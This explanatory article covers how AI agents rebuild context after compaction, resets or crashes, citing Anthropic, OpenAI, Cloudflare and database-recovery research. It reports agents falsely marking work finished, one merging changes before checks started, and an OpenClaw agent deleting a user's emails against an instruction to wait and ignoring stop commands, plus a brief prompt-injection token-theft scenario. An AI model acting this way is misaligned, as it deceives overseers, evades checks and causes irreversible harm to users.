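# How AI agents restart from their own records after forgetting or interruption

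## Why a language-model agent forgets, and what it can restart from

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, receives the result and chooses again until the task is finished. Some runs last for hours or days, but the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each call takes in text and produces more text without changing the model's parameters. If an agent seems to remember at two o'clock what it did at noon, ordinary software has included the noon text in the model's input.

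That software, called the harness, builds the text for each call, runs the actions specified in the model's output, and stores the results. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens (word fragments), and the text in the window at a given moment is the context. An agent forgets when something drops out of the context or a crash erases all of it. For the agent to continue, the harness has to build a new context from whatever it stored.

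### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a request. The harness starts a list containing general instructions for the model, definitions of the tools it may call, a description of its permissions and working directory, and finally the user's request. It sends the list to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command that prints a file. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the entire list again. The model reads the list from the top and responds again. The turn ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call. If the user replies, the harness appends the reply to the same list, and the next turn begins with everything earlier still included.

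Engineers call such requests stateless because each one contains everything the server needs to answer it. OpenAI's interface does let a developer refer to an earlier response instead of resending the history. Codex does not use this option because, according to Bolin, stateless requests are simpler and some customers do not let OpenAI retain their data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the same default, and its *Using the Messages API* directs developers to send the full conversation each time. The company is also testing "message threads", in which its server stores the conversation and the developer sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and even while it is active, the conversation is stored outside the model.

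According to the same documentation, earlier assistant messages do not have to come from Claude, because a developer can write them. The model has no memory of its own to check these messages against, so for practical purposes an agent's past is the text that the harness supplies. For example, someone could insert a message in which the model appears to have already run the tests. Anthropic does cryptographically sign the blocks that hold the model's reasoning, which lets its servers verify those blocks.

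### How a window fills up

Nothing leaves the list automatically, so it grows with every step. Suppose each step adds 4,000 tokens, with a few hundred for the model's reasoning and tool call and the rest for the file or test output that comes back. A window of 200,000 tokens would then fill after 50 steps. Instructions and tool definitions also count towards the limit, so if they take up 20,000 tokens, the window fills after 45 steps.

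According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models have a context window of 1 million tokens, and the others have 200,000. At the same rate, a million tokens gives 250 steps. An agent can still run out of room, because, as Bolin points out, it could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, an effect it calls context rot, so an agent can lose track of something that is still in its window.

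Resending the history at every step also makes the model process the same text repeatedly. Over 50 steps, it processes about 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or roughly 5 million tokens, to work through 200,000 tokens of distinct text. Over 250 steps, the total is about 125 million, or twenty-five times as many tokens for five times as many steps. Providers reduce the repeated computation with prompt caching, which reuses earlier results as long as the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. Caching saves time and money, but cached tokens still take up space in the context window.

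Anthropic's interface rejects a request if the input alone is too long, and if the model reaches the limit while writing, the output stops. Harnesses therefore shorten the context before it reaches the limit. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for running and testing agents, starts doing this at 90% of the window by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. In the example above, that is step 45.

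### One interrupted task, restarted several ways

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a date filter to the invoice export of a small web application and tells it not to change the database schema. The agent spends ten steps reading code and proposes a plan, which the user approves. Over the next fifteen steps, the agent edits the export code with its editing tool, runs a shell command that regenerates a file of sample invoices, and runs the tests. Two of the fourteen tests fail. The agent suspects a time zone problem because the application stores times in UTC, while users type local dates. At step 25, with about 100,000 tokens in the context, the run stops.

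The most complete record an agent can restart from is a session log. The harness adds every message, tool call and result to the end of this log, and nobody rewrites earlier entries, so the log is called "append-only". From it, the harness can give the restarted agent all 100,000 tokens: the user's exact words, the code as the agent read it, the test output and the theory about time zones. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps this log outside the harness, so that after a crash a new harness can fetch it and resume from the last event. But a log can grow larger than any context window, and then the harness must choose which parts to load.

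Compaction replaces older context with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so the run can continue. By default, Inspect prompts the model for an overview of the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and context worth preserving. For the invoice task, the model might write a few hundred words explaining that the filter is written, two tests are failing, time zones are probably the cause and the next step is to convert the dates. The code and test output are no longer in the context, so the agent has to reopen the files if it needs them. Inspect keeps the user's original messages alongside the summary, so the ban on schema changes would survive word for word. If a harness sent only the summary, the ban would be lost unless the model had included it.

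Inspect can also compact a conversation without summarizing it, by dropping the oldest messages or blanking out all but the last three tool results. OpenAI's current method replaces the old conversation with an encrypted item that the model can use but developers cannot read. Whichever method it uses, Inspect keeps the full history and shortens only the model's input. Other harnesses may not keep the history, and Anthropic stresses that compacted messages are recoverable only if something stored them.

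A context reset goes further, clearing the context entirely and starting again from stored files or logs. Often those files are notes, meaning text the model wrote to be read later, such as a progress file or a list of goals. When a developer switches on the feature described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the company's interface automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory first and record progress there, with the warning that "Your context window might be reset at any moment". In the invoice task, the new agent would receive the progress file and, if the harness sends it again, the user's request. If the old agent last updated the file at step 20, before it ran the tests, the file might contain the line "date filter finished". The new agent would then wrongly believe that the filter was finished, and would have no test output in its context to correct that belief.

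In an engineering post on long-running coding work, Anthropic explains that it used resets instead of compaction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it treated as its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, but a clean start did. The resets required extra machinery and tokens, and they depended heavily on the quality of the handover. The problem had largely disappeared with the next model, Opus 4.5, and the engineers dropped the resets. Advice about which method is best can therefore go out of date within one model release.

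The last method can also restore state outside the conversation. A checkpoint is a saved copy of some part of an agent's state at one moment, and a rollback restores an earlier checkpoint and continues from it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the state of the code before each user message. The user can return to any of these points and restore the code, the conversation or both. The invoice task has two such points, the original request and the "go ahead". Rolling both code and conversation back to the "go ahead" removes the edits to the export code and the fifteen steps that produced them. The regenerated sample invoices stay as they are, because Claude Code does not track files changed by a shell command. The line between what a checkpoint restores and what it leaves alone is called its recovery boundary, and here it separates files within the same project folder.

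Restoring only the code removes the filter from the disk, but the conversation still contains the fifteen steps in which the agent wrote and tested it. Unless the user mentions the rollback or the agent rereads the file, the model will reason as if its edits were still in place.

### Older relatives

Database engineers met much of this decades ago. In *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (1981), Gray, McJones and colleagues give the example of a bank transfer, where a crash after debiting one account and before crediting the other must not make the money vanish. System R, an experimental IBM database, kept a log of changes. After a crash, it restored the work of transactions that had finished and undid the work of those that had not. This technique is called write-ahead logging, and PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* states its central rule, that the description of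 a change must reach permanent storage before the change reaches the data files. System R also had "save points", which would let a ticket agent booking several flights back up to the last good leg without retyping the whole itinerary. This is close to what a Claude Code user does with a rollback.

A system with several parts is harder to record, because the parts can't all be recorded at the same instant. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, where several pictures taken at different moments must combine into a scene that makes sense. In its example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. Recording the first process before it sends the token, and the channel between them afterward, produces a combined record with two tokens. Recording the channel before the token is sent, and the process afterward,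 produces a record with none. The system can never be in either state. The paper's algorithm sends marker messages along the channels so that the separately recorded pieces fit together. The Claude Code user who restores only the code gets the same kind of impossible state, with the files from one moment and the conversation from another.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, brings these ideas together for long-running programs. A program saves checkpoints to storage that survives a failure and restarts from one of them. To recover work done after the last checkpoint, it also logs every nondeterministic event, such as an incoming message or an interrupt, and replays those events in their original order after restarting. This depends on what the survey calls the piecewise deterministic assumption. The system must be able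 to identify and log all such events, and between them a program that starts from the same state must always do the same thing. Rollback cannot undo effects on the outside world, such as a character already printed or notes a cash machine has already paid out.

Agents inherit the problem of the outside world unchanged. They strain the rest of the theory in two places.

Software samples a language model's output from a range of possible continuations, so an agent restarted from the same context may act differently. A harness that stored each output can replay past steps without calling the model again, just as older protocols replay logged messages. But if a crash comes after the agent has sent a request and before the harness has recorded it, the restarted model may word the request differently. The receiving service may then not recognise it as a repeat, and the agent can end up paying for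 something twice.

The comparison with a database log is also strained because software copies values into the log, while a model selects and phrases the claims in a note. An agent can therefore reload a note exactly and still be misled by it. Even a session log mixes the two kinds of material. If it includes a message from the model that all tests pass, the log is good evidence that the model wrote the message, but the test output is the evidence for whether the tests passed. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre. The company's memory documentation accordingly advises marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end check. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* also separates instructions that the user wrote from notes that Claude wrote. This seems wise, since the two look much alike once they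 are both in the context.

### Full, crashed or wrong

A harness may have to rebuild a context because the window is full, a process has crashed, or the agent has gone wrong. Each problem needs a different remedy, and it is easy to choose the wrong one.

When the context window fills up, the files are intact and the harness is still running. The only task is to shorten the text, by compaction or a reset, and the risk is leaving out something important. After a crash, the context may have been sound and well within its limit. In that case, replaying the log is better than summarising the context, which would discard information for no benefit. The remaining uncertainty is whether the last action went through, and a wrong assumption about that sometimes has serious consequences.

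An agent may need to recover even if nothing interrupted it. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, include the case of an agent that keeps repeating an ineffective action. Restarting such an agent from a complete log brings back the mistaken idea along with everything else. The newest checkpoint may also be a bad place to restart. In their example, an agent editing a document has an approved version at checkpoint A. It then saves an exploratory edit at checkpoint B, the edit fails a required check, and a later tool call fails too. A system that restores the latest state picks B. It may restore B exactly, and if the agent then repairs the document, the finished work won't show that the restart began from a rejected version.

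The causes can also occur together. If the harness in the invoice task crashed at step 25 and the theory about time zones was wrong, an operator would notice the crash at once. The new harness would replay the log correctly, but the agent would keep converting dates based on the mistaken theory.

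## Notes left for the next session: Anthropic's coding harness

In the invoice example, a new agent believed unfinished work was done because of one premature line in a progress file. Anthropic had the same problem with agents that build whole web applications over many hours, and in November 2025 it published a harness designed to prevent it. Every session starts with an empty context, so the agent works out where the project stands from files that earlier sessions left behind, and it tests the program before adding to it.

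Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares agents working across sessions to a software team that works in shifts, where nobody remembers the previous shift. The example project was a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat website. When agents had only a short request, they tended to attempt the entire application at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. The next agent found half-written code with no explanation and spent much of its session guessing what had happened and getting the basics to work again. Later in a project, a new agent would see how much already worked and declare the job done.

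### How a session starts

The first session has its own prompt, and Anthropic calls the agent that receives it the initializer. The initializer writes a script, `init.sh`, that starts the application, and a file, `claude-progress.txt`, where each agent will log its work. It also expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 for the claude.ai clone. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for example, gives five steps for testing it, ending with a check that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. Each entry has a field called `passes`, which the initializer sets to `false`. The initializer also makes the first commit, or saved version, in git, a program that keeps a history of a project's files.

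Every later session runs a coding agent with a fixed routine. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, set it out roughly like this:

1. The agent checks which directory it is in and reads the progress file. Together with the git log, this spares it from guessing what the last session was doing.
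2. It runs `init.sh` and a quick test of the basics, such as opening a chat and sending a message. If the last session left the application broken, the agent finds out now, before it builds on broken code.
3. It picks exactly one feature that still fails. This keeps it from attempting everything at once, and it is hard to declare victory over a list with 140 failing entries.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out with Puppeteer, a tool that lets software click and type in a web browser.
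5. If the feature works, the agent commits the code and changes `false` to `true`. It also updates the progress file.
6. If any features still fail, the harness starts another session with an empty context.

In the invoice task, this list would have helped where the progress file failed. An agent should change an entry only after a successful check, so the entry for the date filter would still have been `false`. That would have given the new agent good reason to go back to the filter, whatever was written in the progress file.

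That protection depends on how well the agent checks its work. Git stores the exact contents of the files at each commit, so an agent can see what changed and restore a version that worked. But the model writes the progress file and the `passes` fields itself, and a `true` means only that an earlier agent judged that the feature worked. Early agents often got this wrong. According to besthub.dev's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, a condensed version of Anthropic's post, Claude would send the server a few requests from the command line and miss failures that any user of the site would have noticed. Explicit instructions to test in a browser, as a person would, helped a great deal. But the agent couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, so it could still miss bugs that involved them.

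An agent can also damage the list. Anthropic's engineers stored it as JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite JSON than Markdown text. The company also suggests telling the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Both measures make tampering less likely, but an agent that can write to the file can still delete an entry or change a `false` to `true`.

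The routine is also slow. The instructions for *autonomous coding*, a harness of this design packaged on PyPI, allow five to fifteen minutes for each coding session. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

flyingpenguin's *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* dismisses the harness as a notepad. It also objects to the comparison with shift work, arguing that the initializer shapes the whole project while a worker going off shift only passes on its state. Calling the harness structured note-taking is fair but leaves out the testing. The point about the initializer is a good one, and Wilson himself said that it could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. A later agent doesn't remember the discussion behind the list, so it has little reason to question it.

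### The Ralph loop

The programmer Geoffrey Huntley had already described a much simpler version of the idea in July 2025. His "Ralph Wiggum" technique is at its core a script that repeatedly feeds a prompt to a coding agent. In the version that Prabaker and Wilson consider useful, somebody first breaks the plan into features. The agent then takes one task in a fresh session, and when that session ends the script launches another.

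For the invoice task, a Ralph loop might need only a prompt file with the user's request and a list of remaining steps. Each new session would receive the ban on schema changes word for word, whereas some summaries might reword or omit it. But the loop doesn't check the agent's files. If the agent records a feature as finished when it isn't, every later session starts from that error until something exposes it.

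Anthropic also offers a Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code, which keeps a single session going and compacts the context as needed instead of restarting from files. If Claude tries to stop too early, the plugin sends it back to the task until it declares the work complete or reaches a maximum number of rounds. So someone who reports good results with "Ralph" may or may not have been restarting from files.

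Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening from a short script and a JSON file. He thinks most of what Anthropic and Google have added in their products makes the same pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor at scale.

### Why the harness cleared the context

Compaction would have been less work, because Anthropic's software for building agents could already do it automatically. The November post's reason for not relying on it is that compaction "doesn't always pass perfectly clear instructions to the next agent". Even with compaction, agents left half-built features behind.

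Anthropic's follow-up of March 2026 gives a more specific reason, Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early. The engineers call this "context anxiety", a name for the behaviour and not a finding about what the model feels. It differs from declaring victory early, in which the agent misjudges the state of the project and a feature list can correct the mistake. An agent with context anxiety may start to wrap up even after correctly identifying that features are missing.

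Compaction frees up room just as a reset does, so it is not obvious why a summary failed to cure this. Anthropic's explanation is that the agent continues a shortened version of the same conversation instead of starting fresh. Anthropic's later *Prompting best practices* lists Sonnet 4.5 as one of only two models that track how much of their context window remains. And according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a much newer model, Fable 5 occasionally offers to summarise and hand over in very long sessions, mostly when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. So the countdown itself may set off the habit. That would be easy to fix, and Anthropic does advise developers to hide the number where they can.

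After the engineers dropped the resets with Opus 4.5, each agent ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The November post had named Opus 4.5 as an example of a model that fell short, even with compaction, when it had only a high-level prompt. In March the same model had a detailed specification, worked on one feature at a time and received criticism from another agent. The March result is therefore evidence that compaction works inside a well-structured harness, but little evidence that compaction is enough on its own or that the newer model made the November setup unnecessary.

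Anthropic's accounts also differ on when the habit disappeared. Prabaker says Opus 4.5 had it and Opus 4.6 didn't, which puts the change one model later than the March post does. These are engineers' impressions of their own runs, so a developer shouldn't assume a model is free of the habit without watching it work.

### A second agent to check the work

A reset does not stop an agent from sincerely reporting unfinished work as finished. The March post attributes this partly to language models' tendency to judge the output of language models leniently. Having the same agent decide what to build and what to test probably makes the problem worse, because a requirement it overlooked in the code is likely to be missing from the tests as well.

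*Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives an example from outside Anthropic. Meiklejohn told his Claude agent to write tests for every new behaviour. It wrote 154, but none covered the core flow of his site. The agent also set up automatic checks on each change, then found a way to merge changes before the checks started. The rules technically allowed this because no checks were running yet. A progress file that recorded "154 tests written, automatic checks configured" would have been accurate but badly misleading.

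In Anthropic's March harness, three agents share the work. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, leaving out detailed technical decisions so that an early mistake won't spread through everything built on it. A generator writes the code. An evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would, and grades the result. Before the generator writes any code for a feature, it and the evaluator exchange proposals through files until they agree on what "done" means. For one stage of a game-making program, the agreement listed 27 criteria for the level editor alone. If the work falls below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the stage fails and the generator gets details of what went wrong.

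The March post compares how Opus 4.5 alone and the full harness handled a request for a retro game maker. The lone agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200, according to a summary by yx-yan. The lone agent's program looked plausible, but in play mode the characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game, although one wall was too high to jump over.

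The comparison used one run of each kind, and the harness had a planner and about twenty times the budget, so we can't tell from it how much the evaluator contributed. The individual bugs are better evidence. For example, Prabaker mentions a fault in how the server matched web addresses to functions, which the evaluator found by using the program. The generator's unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of code) had missed the fault, which could have broken the application in real use.

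The evaluator was a poor judge in early runs. It found real problems but then generated reasons to approve the work anyway, and it tested only superficially. The engineer read its logs to find where his verdict differed, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. This was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Prabaker says this is because spotting a fault takes less skill than avoiding one, just as a diner can recognise a bad meal without being able to cook a better one.

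With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music-production program, so it was no longer rushing to finish. The whole run cost $124. The evaluator still found a record button that switched on and off without recording, and audio clips that the user couldn't drag along the timeline. The engineer found that the evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on easier tasks.

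Anthropic's advice on checking work has changed with newer models. It now says that Opus 5 checks its own work well unprompted, and that old instructions to verify can make it check too much. But for Fable 5, it says separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-criticism. It also recommends telling Fable 5 to compare every claim of progress with a tool result from the session. In the company's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks meant to provoke them.

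### Resets or continuity on current models

Anthropic still suggests resets, although it has retired Sonnet 4.5, the model that made them essential, from its own platforms. *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, advises developers to consider starting a new context instead of compacting the old one, because recent models are so good at working out a project's state from its files. The suggested opening is close to the November 2025 routine: the model checks the directory, reads the progress notes, test records and git log, and runs a basic test before building anything. For harnesses that do compact, the guide supplies a prompt telling the model it can keep working past the context limit.

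The best reason to reset is that the new agent has to read the project's current code, while an agent continuing from a summary reads a description of it. If the old agent was pursuing a mistaken theory, such as the time zones in the invoice task, a new agent might also look elsewhere, provided nobody recorded the theory in the notes as fact. Prabaker and Wilson warn that summaries lose information and can drift. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes advice for cases where a summary drops constraints, decisions or exact details. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer whose advice vibecodehq reports, says compaction goes wrong when the model can't predict where the work is heading, for instance after a long debugging session. He starts a new session for each new task.

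The argument for continuity starts with what the agent knows but hasn't written down. By step 25 of the invoice task, the agent might have ruled out three explanations for the failing tests without recording any of them in its progress file. A model summarizing the session at that point can include all three because they are still in its context. After a reset, the new agent may spend an hour ruling them out again. It also has to reread the files and rerun the opening tests. If that takes five of the 45 steps that fit in a window, a ninth of every session is used up before any work begins. Shihipar makes the same point about related tasks, saying that an agent that has just built a feature should write its documentation in the same session because it has already read the code. Continuous runs also need less machinery, and with a window of a million tokens, many tasks will finish before either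 summarizing or resetting is necessary.

The March harness kept its context going through compaction while also storing specifications, agreements and feedback on disk, where every agent could read them and a person could pick up the project later. Combining compaction with files looks like the safer default for long work, because the files still let a developer reset when a run goes wrong.

An audience member at the talk proposed fixed levels of context use at which a model goes from sharp to degraded, but neither speaker endorsed them. Wilson suggested trying both methods on the task and comparing the results. A harness that worked last year also needs to be tested again. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Shihipar reports that the company deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models and measured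 no loss on its coding evaluations.

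## A log kept outside the model: Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic's coding harness kept its progress file and git history in the project folder, so the next session could use them only if the folder survived. Managed Agents, a service still in beta, runs agents on Anthropic's servers, where a machine can fail in the middle of a task. Its main record is a session log, which Anthropic stores apart from the harness and the machine where the agent edits files.

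### One container for everything

In the first version, the session log, the harness and the agent's files shared a single container, an isolated environment that works much like a small computer. The agent could edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design connections between the parts. But when a container failed, the session was lost. In the invoice task, a failure at step 25 would have destroyed the edited code, the test output and the user's request, leaving nothing to restart from.

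A frozen container was almost as troublesome. From outside, engineers could see only its event stream, where a harness bug, a network fault and a dead container all looked the same. To tell them apart, someone had to open a command line inside the container, which often also held customers' data. Anthropic says this essentially left it unable to debug. The container also held access tokens for other services, alongside the code the model had written, so an attacker could hide instructions in something the agent read and try to make it reveal the tokens.

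The engineers then separated the session log, the harness, and the sandbox, a container where the agent runs code and edits files. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and getting text back. Code in the sandbox can't access the tokens. Any part can fail without taking the others down.

### When the sandbox dies

Suppose the invoice task's sandbox fails at step 25, during the tests. The harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error. If the model calls the tool again, the service can set up a new container from a standard recipe. The conversation then continues with all 25 steps still in the context.

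The new container may not have the agent's work in it. For a git project, the recipe clones the repository, which brings back only what somebody had already pushed. Anthropic also checkpoints the container whenever a session goes idle, according to the company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). But the invoice session last went idle while it waited for the user to approve the plan, before the agent had edited anything. Either way, the date filter would be missing from the disk while the context still showed the agent writing it. A code-only rollback produces the same mismatch. The tool error is the agent's main clue that it should check the disk. It could then repeat the edits from its earlier tool calls and rerun the command that made the sample invoices.

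OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* describes a similar split for sandboxes that customers run themselves and is more explicit about the limits. A replacement machine doesn't recover the old files, even if it reuses the old identifier, so customers have to arrange their own storage or snapshots. Reconnecting doesn't restart a command that the disconnection killed. An agent can finish its turn after a disconnection makes one of its tools fail, so OpenAI tells developers to inspect the tool results as well as the final response.

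Anthropic also keeps the log and the files for different lengths of time. Sandbox files last at most 30 days from the sandbox's creation, however active the session is, according to *Claude Managed Agents Sessions*, a user's notes on the company's documentation. The conversation history lasts until the customer deletes the session. If a user returned to the invoice task on day 31, the agent would have its complete history but a new sandbox without the earlier files.

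### When the harness dies

Now suppose the sandbox is fine and the harness crashes. Recovery goes like this:

1. Before the crash, the harness has been writing events to the session log as the agent works.
2. The service starts a new harness and wakes it with the session's identifier.
3. The new harness uses the identifier to fetch the log.
4. It builds a context from the log and resumes from the last event.

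Engineers call such a harness stateless because nothing inside it has to be saved, so any new harness can take over the session. In the invoice task, the new harness would recover the record of all 25 steps, and the edited files would still be in the sandbox. Unlike a progress file, the log doesn't depend on the model remembering to update it. It would contain the output from the two failing tests even if the model hadn't thought them worth noting.

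Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists a tool call and its result as separate events. A crash can therefore leave a call at the end of the log with no result, and the log won't show the new harness whether the command ran.

A log also can't restore a request that was never written to it. If a customer includes the first message when creating a session, Anthropic promises in *Start a session* that the service will store the message before confirming that the session exists. OpenAI does not guarantee that input still waiting to be processed will survive a crash, and tells developers to check what happened before sending it again.

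The service cannot recover automatically from every failure. Anthropic's *Session operations* distinguishes "rescheduling", which means the service is retrying after a temporary error, from "terminated", which can mean the error was unrecoverable.

The customer's own program can also lose its connection while the agent keeps working. Anthropic recommends that the program catch up by opening a new stream of live events, then fetching the full history, and finally skipping any live event whose identifier is already in the history. A stream carries only events that occur after it opens, so a program that fetched the history first could miss events that occurred between the fetch and the stream's opening.

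### Getting discarded text back

Anthropic says that the session is not Claude's context window, meaning that the log keeps every event while this harness determines which events the model receives and in what form. When a session outgrows the context window, the harness compacts the context but does not change the log.

The harness can fetch part of the log by position with the function `getEvents`. Suppose it compacts the invoice conversation at step 45, and at step 60 the agent needs the exact wording of a test failure from step 24. At the earlier rate of 4,000 tokens per step, fetching steps 23 to 25 would add about 12,000 tokens to the context, while reloading all 45 steps would add 180,000. Anthropic also suggests rewinding a few events before a moment to see what led up to it, or rereading the relevant context before an action.

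The argument for this design is that nobody can reliably predict which parts of a conversation later steps will need. If the harness leaves out something that turns out to matter, it can fetch the text from the log, which would be impossible if it had deleted the only copy. Anthropic can also change how it compacts conversations without losing old sessions, because a new harness can build a different context from the original events. That flexibility seems well worth having, given how quickly Anthropic's context resets became unnecessary.

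But something has to prompt the agent to fetch from the log. In the example, the agent knew that a test had failed and roughly when. If the summary had omitted the ban on schema changes, the agent would have had no reason to look for it, because a summary doesn't show what it leaves out. Fetching by position makes this harder still, because the agent has to know where in the session something happened.

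Ordinary software could solve part of the problem. The log labels events by type, so a harness could find every user message and put it back in the context word for word, much as Inspect does when it compacts. That would preserve the ban on schema changes, but not an important detail in the output of step 12, because no simple rule would pick that output out from the others.

Anthropic's post describes the interface but does not test whether agents look things up when they should. It calls the part that reads the log the "brain", which covers both the model and the harness, so it isn't clear which of them is supposed to notice that something needs looking up. The Tübingen compaction experiments include a trial of saving an agent's full history to disk.

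The hosted version stores transcripts until someone deletes them, so it does not qualify for Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement, according to the *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Customers who need zero data retention can run the whole service on their own infrastructure. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who worried about being locked into Anthropic's software and format. That worry is reasonable, and running the service oneself only partly addresses it because the history would still be in Anthropic's format.

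### A faster start

The split also made sessions respond sooner. In the old design, every session had to wait for its container to copy the repository, start up and fetch pending events, even if the agent never used a file. Now that the harness runs outside the container, the model can start as soon as the harness has fetched the pending events. Anthropic reports that the median time to the first token of a response fell by roughly 60%, and that the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

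At first, the harness started a sandbox only when the model called a tool that needed one. Anthropic says startup now begins as soon as the customer creates the session, so the first tool call doesn't have to wait for it either.

These figures measure speed. A session that starts quickly can still have the wrong files or repeat a command that had already succeeded. Neither of Anthropic's posts about the design reports how often a crashed session resumes correctly.

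### Cloudflare's agents and what to save first

Agents on Cloudflare's platform restart routinely. They spend most of their time waiting for people, other programs or scheduled times, so Cloudflare shuts down an agent's process after about two minutes without activity and restarts it when something happens. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need to run at once. A software update or a crash can also stop an agent in the middle of a task.

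According to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, an agent that restarts keeps anything its code has saved to its database, including scheduled wake-ups. It loses ordinary variables, running timers, open network requests and any code that was waiting for a reply. Cloudflare's chat agents save all their messages automatically, but for other work the developer has to decide in advance what the agent will need after a restart.

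Cloudflare advises saving a checkpoint before resource-intensive work. In its example, a project manager agent gathers material for a task, saves a checkpoint marked "prepared", and gives the task to a second agent. When the result comes back, the first agent saves another checkpoint marked "executed" and then records the task as complete. If the process stops after "executed", the recovery code only has to record the completion, because the result is already in the checkpoint. If it stops after "prepared", the recovery code runs the task again.

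Cloudflare stresses that this is "not automatic replay" and that the developer decides what recovery means, which takes some care. In the example, if the process dies after the second agent finishes but before saving "executed", the second agent does the whole job again. The sample code also gathers the material again after a crash, even though the "prepared" checkpoint already contains it.

A crash while the model is writing needs different treatment, because the broken connection can't be resumed. With OpenAI's models, an agent that saved the response's identifier can fetch the finished response without paying for more tokens. With Claude, Cloudflare's method saves the partial response and sends an artificial user message asking the model to continue. It would be sensible to label that message in the history, since no user wrote it. If the interrupted turn is more than a few minutes old,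 Cloudflare suggests that the developer may want to save the partial answer without continuing it, because a reply that suddenly resumes could surprise the user.

After the process restarts, the model still needs a context. Cloudflare offers three ways to build one. The agent can replay the full conversation, which is simple but makes the model process all of it again. It can save a short note, before going to sleep, of what it is waiting for and what to do if that succeeds or fails. Or it can use a structured plan, which shows, for example, that it is on step 3 of 7 and has just received the result. Cloudflare considers the plan the most robust option for long-running agents.

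A plan is compact, and in Cloudflare's example ordinary code updates it, so the model can't forget to. But the code marks a step "complete" whenever the function that runs it returns without an error. Suppose "add the date filter" were step 3 of the invoice plan, and the function returned normally with two tests still failing. The plan would show step 3 as complete, and after a restart the agent would go on to step 4. It would make the same mistake as the agent that read "date filter finished" in a progress file, except that here software wrote the false entry.

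## An instruction lost in a summary: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

In the invoice task, the ban on schema changes is a standing constraint, an instruction that limits how an agent may do a task and stays in force until the user withdraws it. A summary can drop such an instruction without any sign that something is missing. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, believes an agent lost one of her instructions this way in February 2026. She had told it to wait for her approval, but it started clearing out her inbox.

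Yue was using a Mac mini to run OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and chat apps. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes her posts and describes her screenshot. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot shows it running commands to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

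Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, and retellings exaggerated the damage. Ahmed quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The agent told Yue it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

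### What Yue saw and what she inferred

Yue says that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that compaction lost her instruction. The workflow had run well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. If she is right, that success was little evidence of how the workflow would handle the real inbox, because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

This diagnosis is plausible, but her posts don't confirm it, because they show the instruction, the deletions and the stop messages but not the summary. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software saves each summary in the session transcript and keeps the full history on disk. Anyone with access to those files could check whether the summary included the instruction.

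The agent's apology doesn't show whether the summary had kept Yue's instruction, though it seems to contradict her diagnosis. When she asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just put the rule back into the context, so the model could have written the same reply either way.

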